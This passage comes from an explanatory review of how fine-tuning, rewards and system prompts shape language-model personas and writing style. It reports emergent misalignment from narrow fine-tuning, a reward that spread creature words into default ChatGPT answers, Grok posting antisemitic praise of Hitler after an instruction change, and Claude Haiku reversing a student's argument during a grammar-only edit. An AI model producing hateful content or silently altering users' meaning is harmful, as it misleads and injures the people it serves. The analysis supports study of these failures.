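As long as the model stays in the normal range, the second term is zero and nothing changes. In tests with prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, the limit roughly halved the rate of such answers without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how well the model writes fiction or imitates an unusual writer. The limit seems quite likely to make it worse at both, because both require it to leave the assistant's usual region.

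Anand and colleagues also found that in many models, part of the assistant-like style lies along a single direction, but nobody seems to have checked whether it is the same one.

### Selecting old voices or building new ones

Most of these results fit the idea that fine-tuning selects among voices the model learned in pretraining. The changes need little data, and Wang and colleagues reversed most of one change with about 120 examples. The features that produce the changes also respond to similar characters in ordinary text. Vectors taken from a base model still steer its post-trained version, as we would expect if post-training mainly changed which character the model plays by default.

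Some researchers instead explain emergent misalignment as erosion, in which narrow training wears away the good behaviour that post-training had added. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) states this view in its title. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, as the erosion view predicts. But these models also had more good behaviour to lose, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

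Erosion is probably not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, two base models also became significantly more misaligned in one of their two runs, although they had no post-training to erode. Erosion also doesn't easily explain the bird-name results, because losing trained politeness wouldn't make a model act Victorian.

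Some evidence also supports the idea that fine-tuning builds something new. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues, who found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. They also cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes unlike those in their pretraining text. Most styles should be easier to learn than chess, because a model can assemble them from words and constructions it already uses.

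New combinations may be more common than entirely new voices. When Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of bad behaviour that different training sets produced, no misaligned model matched the pattern of any single feature, and each seemed to mix several existing ones. Fine-tuning can also attach an existing voice to a new cue. Nothing in ordinary text connects the name Michael with the nineteenth century, so Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuning must have created that connection, even if the model could already write in the old-fashioned voice.

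The evidence for selection has a bias that is difficult to remove. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it could hardly have learned a feature that first appeared during fine-tuning. Researchers build a persona vector from a trait they can name and request, which favours the kinds of character people have written about. Marks and colleagues call this a possible streetlight effect. If representations carried over from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will find mostly old ones whatever the real proportions are.

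Better tools could reduce this bias. Wang and colleagues mention crosscoders, which learn one list of features from two versions of a model and so can include features that only the later version has. Researchers could also teach one model an invented style that appears nowhere in the training data, and teach another model a rare but existing style of similar complexity. If fine-tuning mostly selects among styles the model already has, the invented style should need many more examples and should spread less readily to other subjects.

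## What happens in products people use

In a finished product, the developer chooses most of the style before the user types anything. Training determines which style the model uses when nobody asks for one, and the system prompt adjusts it. Users can then pick a setting, write standing instructions or word their requests differently.

The default also changes often. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list four changes to the tone of ChatGPT's fast "Instant" models between 22 January and 16 March 2026. OpenAI first made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with a new system prompt. Less than three weeks later, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". This second change probably came from further training, since it also reached programmers who use the model outside ChatGPT. In March, OpenAI reduced needless caveats in the next model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and then teasers such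 as "You'll never believe…". A study of "ChatGPT's style" may therefore describe a style that OpenAI kept for only a few weeks.

### Menus and written instructions

ChatGPT users can keep the default style or choose one of six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* gives sample answers for each, and Infobae's *Activa la personalidad de ChatGPT que más te guste* listed the same six in August 2026. The Cynical answer to a question about whether ants farm fungi adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks, while the Efficient answer gives only the facts.

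Some of the other samples differ less than their labels suggest. When a user worries because a message has gone unanswered for an hour, the Cynical and Quirky answers both begin by saying that the user's brain is "doing that thing", and the default and Friendly answers also explain how brains fill silences. The Professional answer about how to spend a rainy day opens with "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here", which few people would write at work. OpenAI presumably picked samples that show the settings at their best.

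None of the samples is hostile or careless, and OpenAI describes even Cynical as irreverent but not hostile. The personalities are different moods of one competent, well-meaning assistant. The user's choice mostly affects conversation. If a user asks for an email, a social media post or some code, ChatGPT follows the request and its context, and may not use the chosen personality. Someone who selects Cynical and then asks for a reply to the post about the high street may well get a courteous one.

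OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four more controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emojis. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates them to 19 December 2025. Turning warmth down should leave an answer as long and complete as before. But in OpenAI's example of advice for a job interview, only the cooler version recommends researching the company, so the control seems to change some content as well as tone.

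Custom instructions, saved memories and requests made during a conversation can override these settings. Since September 2026, ChatGPT Work, which handles tasks such as drafting emails and reports, can also learn a style from the user's Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint, so users don't have to paste in samples. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPT Work、GmailやSlackから「自分らしい文章」を学習する新機能* (2026), it imitates favourite phrases, typical endings and habits of capitalisation. In the imitation tests by Wang and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the first two samples, so a whole inbox may help less than expected.

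Anthropic also offered a menu of styles for Claude. Its *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* announced presets such as Formal and Concise, along with custom styles based on a user's own writing. By mid-2026 Anthropic was removing the menu. According to its *Styles are moving to skills*, the Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets will disappear, and custom styles will become skills, which are saved instructions that a user can switch on. A style called "concise pirate", for example, becomes the command "/concise-pirate-style". Users can also write instructions that apply to all their conversations or to a single project (Anthropic, *Understanding Claude's personalization features*).

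The converted styles are off by default, so a user who does nothing goes back to Claude's ordinary style. OpenAI also moved users to the default when it retired a personality called Nerdy in March 2026. In September it announced plans to retire custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their creator's instructions) and to offer a way to move them to plugins.

It is hard to tell how many people choose a style. Komando (2026) claims in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone settings. This is plausible, but a consumer-advice column is weak evidence. OpenAI has reported that the Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. If each of the six remaining alternatives to the default had been equally popular, the seven together would have produced 17.5% of responses. Even that figure wouldn't be the share of users who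 chose a style, because people who change the settings may chat more.

### Goblins

The Nerdy personality produced a small share of responses, but its training affected the others too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of the company's models to that training.

Users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, the creatures became more common still, and the company looked at where they occurred. Nerdy's 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that makes them far more frequent under Nerdy than elsewhere:

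$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

The Nerdy system prompt explains part of this, because it told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. It compared answers that its models had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding Nerdy tended to favour the answers with creature words.

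That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The tuned-policy formula doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A simple explanation is that training raised a creature word's raw score by about the same amount, c, under every prompt, which multiplies its odds by eᶜ. With c = 1.4, "goblin" would become about four times as likely, whether its probability had been one in a thousand or one in a million.

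The persona selection model suggests a different explanation, that rewarding mentions of goblins made a whimsical character more likely in general. If so, other whimsical habits should have spread too, including some the reward didn't favour. OpenAI found other tic words (raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons), but the same reward may have encouraged them all.

Later training on models' own answers probably worsened their habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found many mentions of both in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate.

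OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and creature words became rarer in responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the release notes, OpenAI said it made the change "to simplify options and improve response quality"; it published its account of the goblins six weeks later. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to suppress them. The word "gremlin" still appeared at least once in the company's help pages, where the Friendly sample about teaching a raccoon tennis includes the phrase "a fuzzy chaos gremlin".

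In this case, a user's choice of setting had much less influence than it appeared to. People who kept the default got some of the vocabulary of a personality they hadn't chosen, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The evidence that the reward caused this is strong but not experimental. A direct test would train the same model with and without the reward and compare how often each version used the words under the default prompt.

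The case also doesn't show how many of an assistant's habits started this way. Goblins are easy to notice because people rarely mention them in answers about software. If a reward made a model use "however" slightly too often, that habit could spread in the same way without anyone complaining.

### Grok in July 2025

The goblins spread over several generations of models. A change to a prompt can have a much larger effect within hours, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X.

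Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the model receives a post. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

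The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes instructions in an update that told Grok to make politically incorrect statements freely and not to follow mainstream opinion blindly. The instructions also led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that Grok went on to praise Adolf Hitler and make sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. The company later removed the old code and began publishing Grok's system prompt.

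Telling a model to mirror a post's tone makes that post much stronger evidence of how the reply should sound. This would do little harm in a thread about gardening, but in a thread full of extremists it makes extremism the most likely style.

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", which can be only partly right. As The Decoder describes them, the instructions didn't ask for praise of Hitler, so that content must have come from users' posts, the model's training or both. Another model might have responded to the same prompt by being merely blunt. The incident shows that Grok could still write in this style after post-training, and that a change outside the model was enough to bring it out, if xAI's account is correct.

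During the incident, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suspected that xAI had quietly released a new model. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her as saying that a fix would probably require retraining. xAI said it removed the faulty instructions instead. However, it had also announced that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, so if the antisemitic posts stopped, outsiders couldn't tell which measure had stopped them.

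It is also unclear how much the instructions from the July 4 weekend contributed, because the second change followed within days. xAI could find out by giving the same model the same posts again and removing one instruction at a time. It would also need to check all of Grok's replies from those 16 hours to see what proportion were antisemitic.

### Essays written with a model

When people use an assistant to write under their own names, its style can replace theirs. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested this with 100 native English speakers in the United States, who wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked.

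Of those 55 participants, 28 used the model lightly or not at all. They reported that it had generated less than 40% of their text, and the researchers checked this against their chats. The rest used it heavily. Compared with essays by the group without access, the heavy users' essays had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, and were 69% more likely to be neutral on the question. Light users' essays resembled those of the group without access.

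Compared with the group without access, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. But they were about equally satisfied with their essays and reported struggling just as much with the writing. If that is typical, a developer can't tell from satisfaction ratings that its assistant is replacing people's styles.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more inclined to let the model write the essay, which could explain part of the increase in neutral essays. The fair comparison is between everyone with access and everyone without it. If light users wrote as they would have without the model, the drop in pronouns across the whole group with access would be about 25%, half the published figure.

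A second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled how the models were used. It used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

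| Word class | Students' own revisions | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | typically under 5% change | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
| Adjectives | typically under 5% change | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |

Asking for minimal edits therefore made surprisingly little difference. The researchers found that the models changed the essays' meaning and emotional language even more without the experts' comments, so comments that required larger edits, such as requests for better evidence, don't seem to explain the changes.

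Some edits also changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Told to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" and kept the conclusion, but reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

The researchers conclude that models fail to infer and preserve writers' preferences. The heavy users' complaints about voice support this directly. The revision experiment supports it less directly, because the researchers compared the models' versions with the students' own revisions without asking the students whether they liked the models' versions. A student might have welcomed more adjectives but is much less likely to have welcomed a reversed argument.

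Professional writing shows a similar change in emphasis. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as machine-written, although the conference forbade such reviews. The researchers compared about 9,000 of them with human reviews of the same papers. The machine-written reviews mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often and focused less on whether a paper was clear. Their scores were also higher, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 in the results section, although the abstract gives the difference as a full point.

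### Whether people are starting to write alike

The students' own revisions moved their essays in many directions, but all three models moved the essays in much the same direction, into a region of the researchers' map of meanings that no human essay had occupied. If many people revise their work with models, their texts should become more alike. The researchers cite several studies that found such convergence, including one by Sourati and colleagues (2026). They also cite Yakura and colleagues (2024), who found that people had begun to adopt models' language patterns in speech.

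Other findings show little or no change in how people write. Light use left the essays about money as varied as before. Gude and colleagues found that writing in the *New York Times* hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and in the navigation experiment, people showed little sign of adopting a chatbot's style. These results don't necessarily conflict with the others, because newspaper editors may remove traces of an assistant's style, and a person can submit a model's prose without learning to write like it.

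The average variety of a collection can also rise while models are making part of it uniform. Let a be the share of texts that models wrote, and let d be the average difference between two texts, which may both be human (HH), both be machine-written (MM) or be one of each (HM). For two texts picked at random,

$$\bar d=(1-a)^2d_{HH}+2a(1-a)\,d_{HM}+a^2d_{MM}$$

In an invented example, two human texts differ by 0.5, two machine texts by 0.2, and a human text and a machine text by 0.6, since the models write unlike people. With no machine text, the average difference is 0.50. When models write 21% of the texts, as in the conference reviews, the average rises slightly to 0.52, because mixed pairs are common and only one pair in 23 is entirely machine-written. It returns to 0.50 when models write 40% of the texts and falls to 0.28 at 90%.
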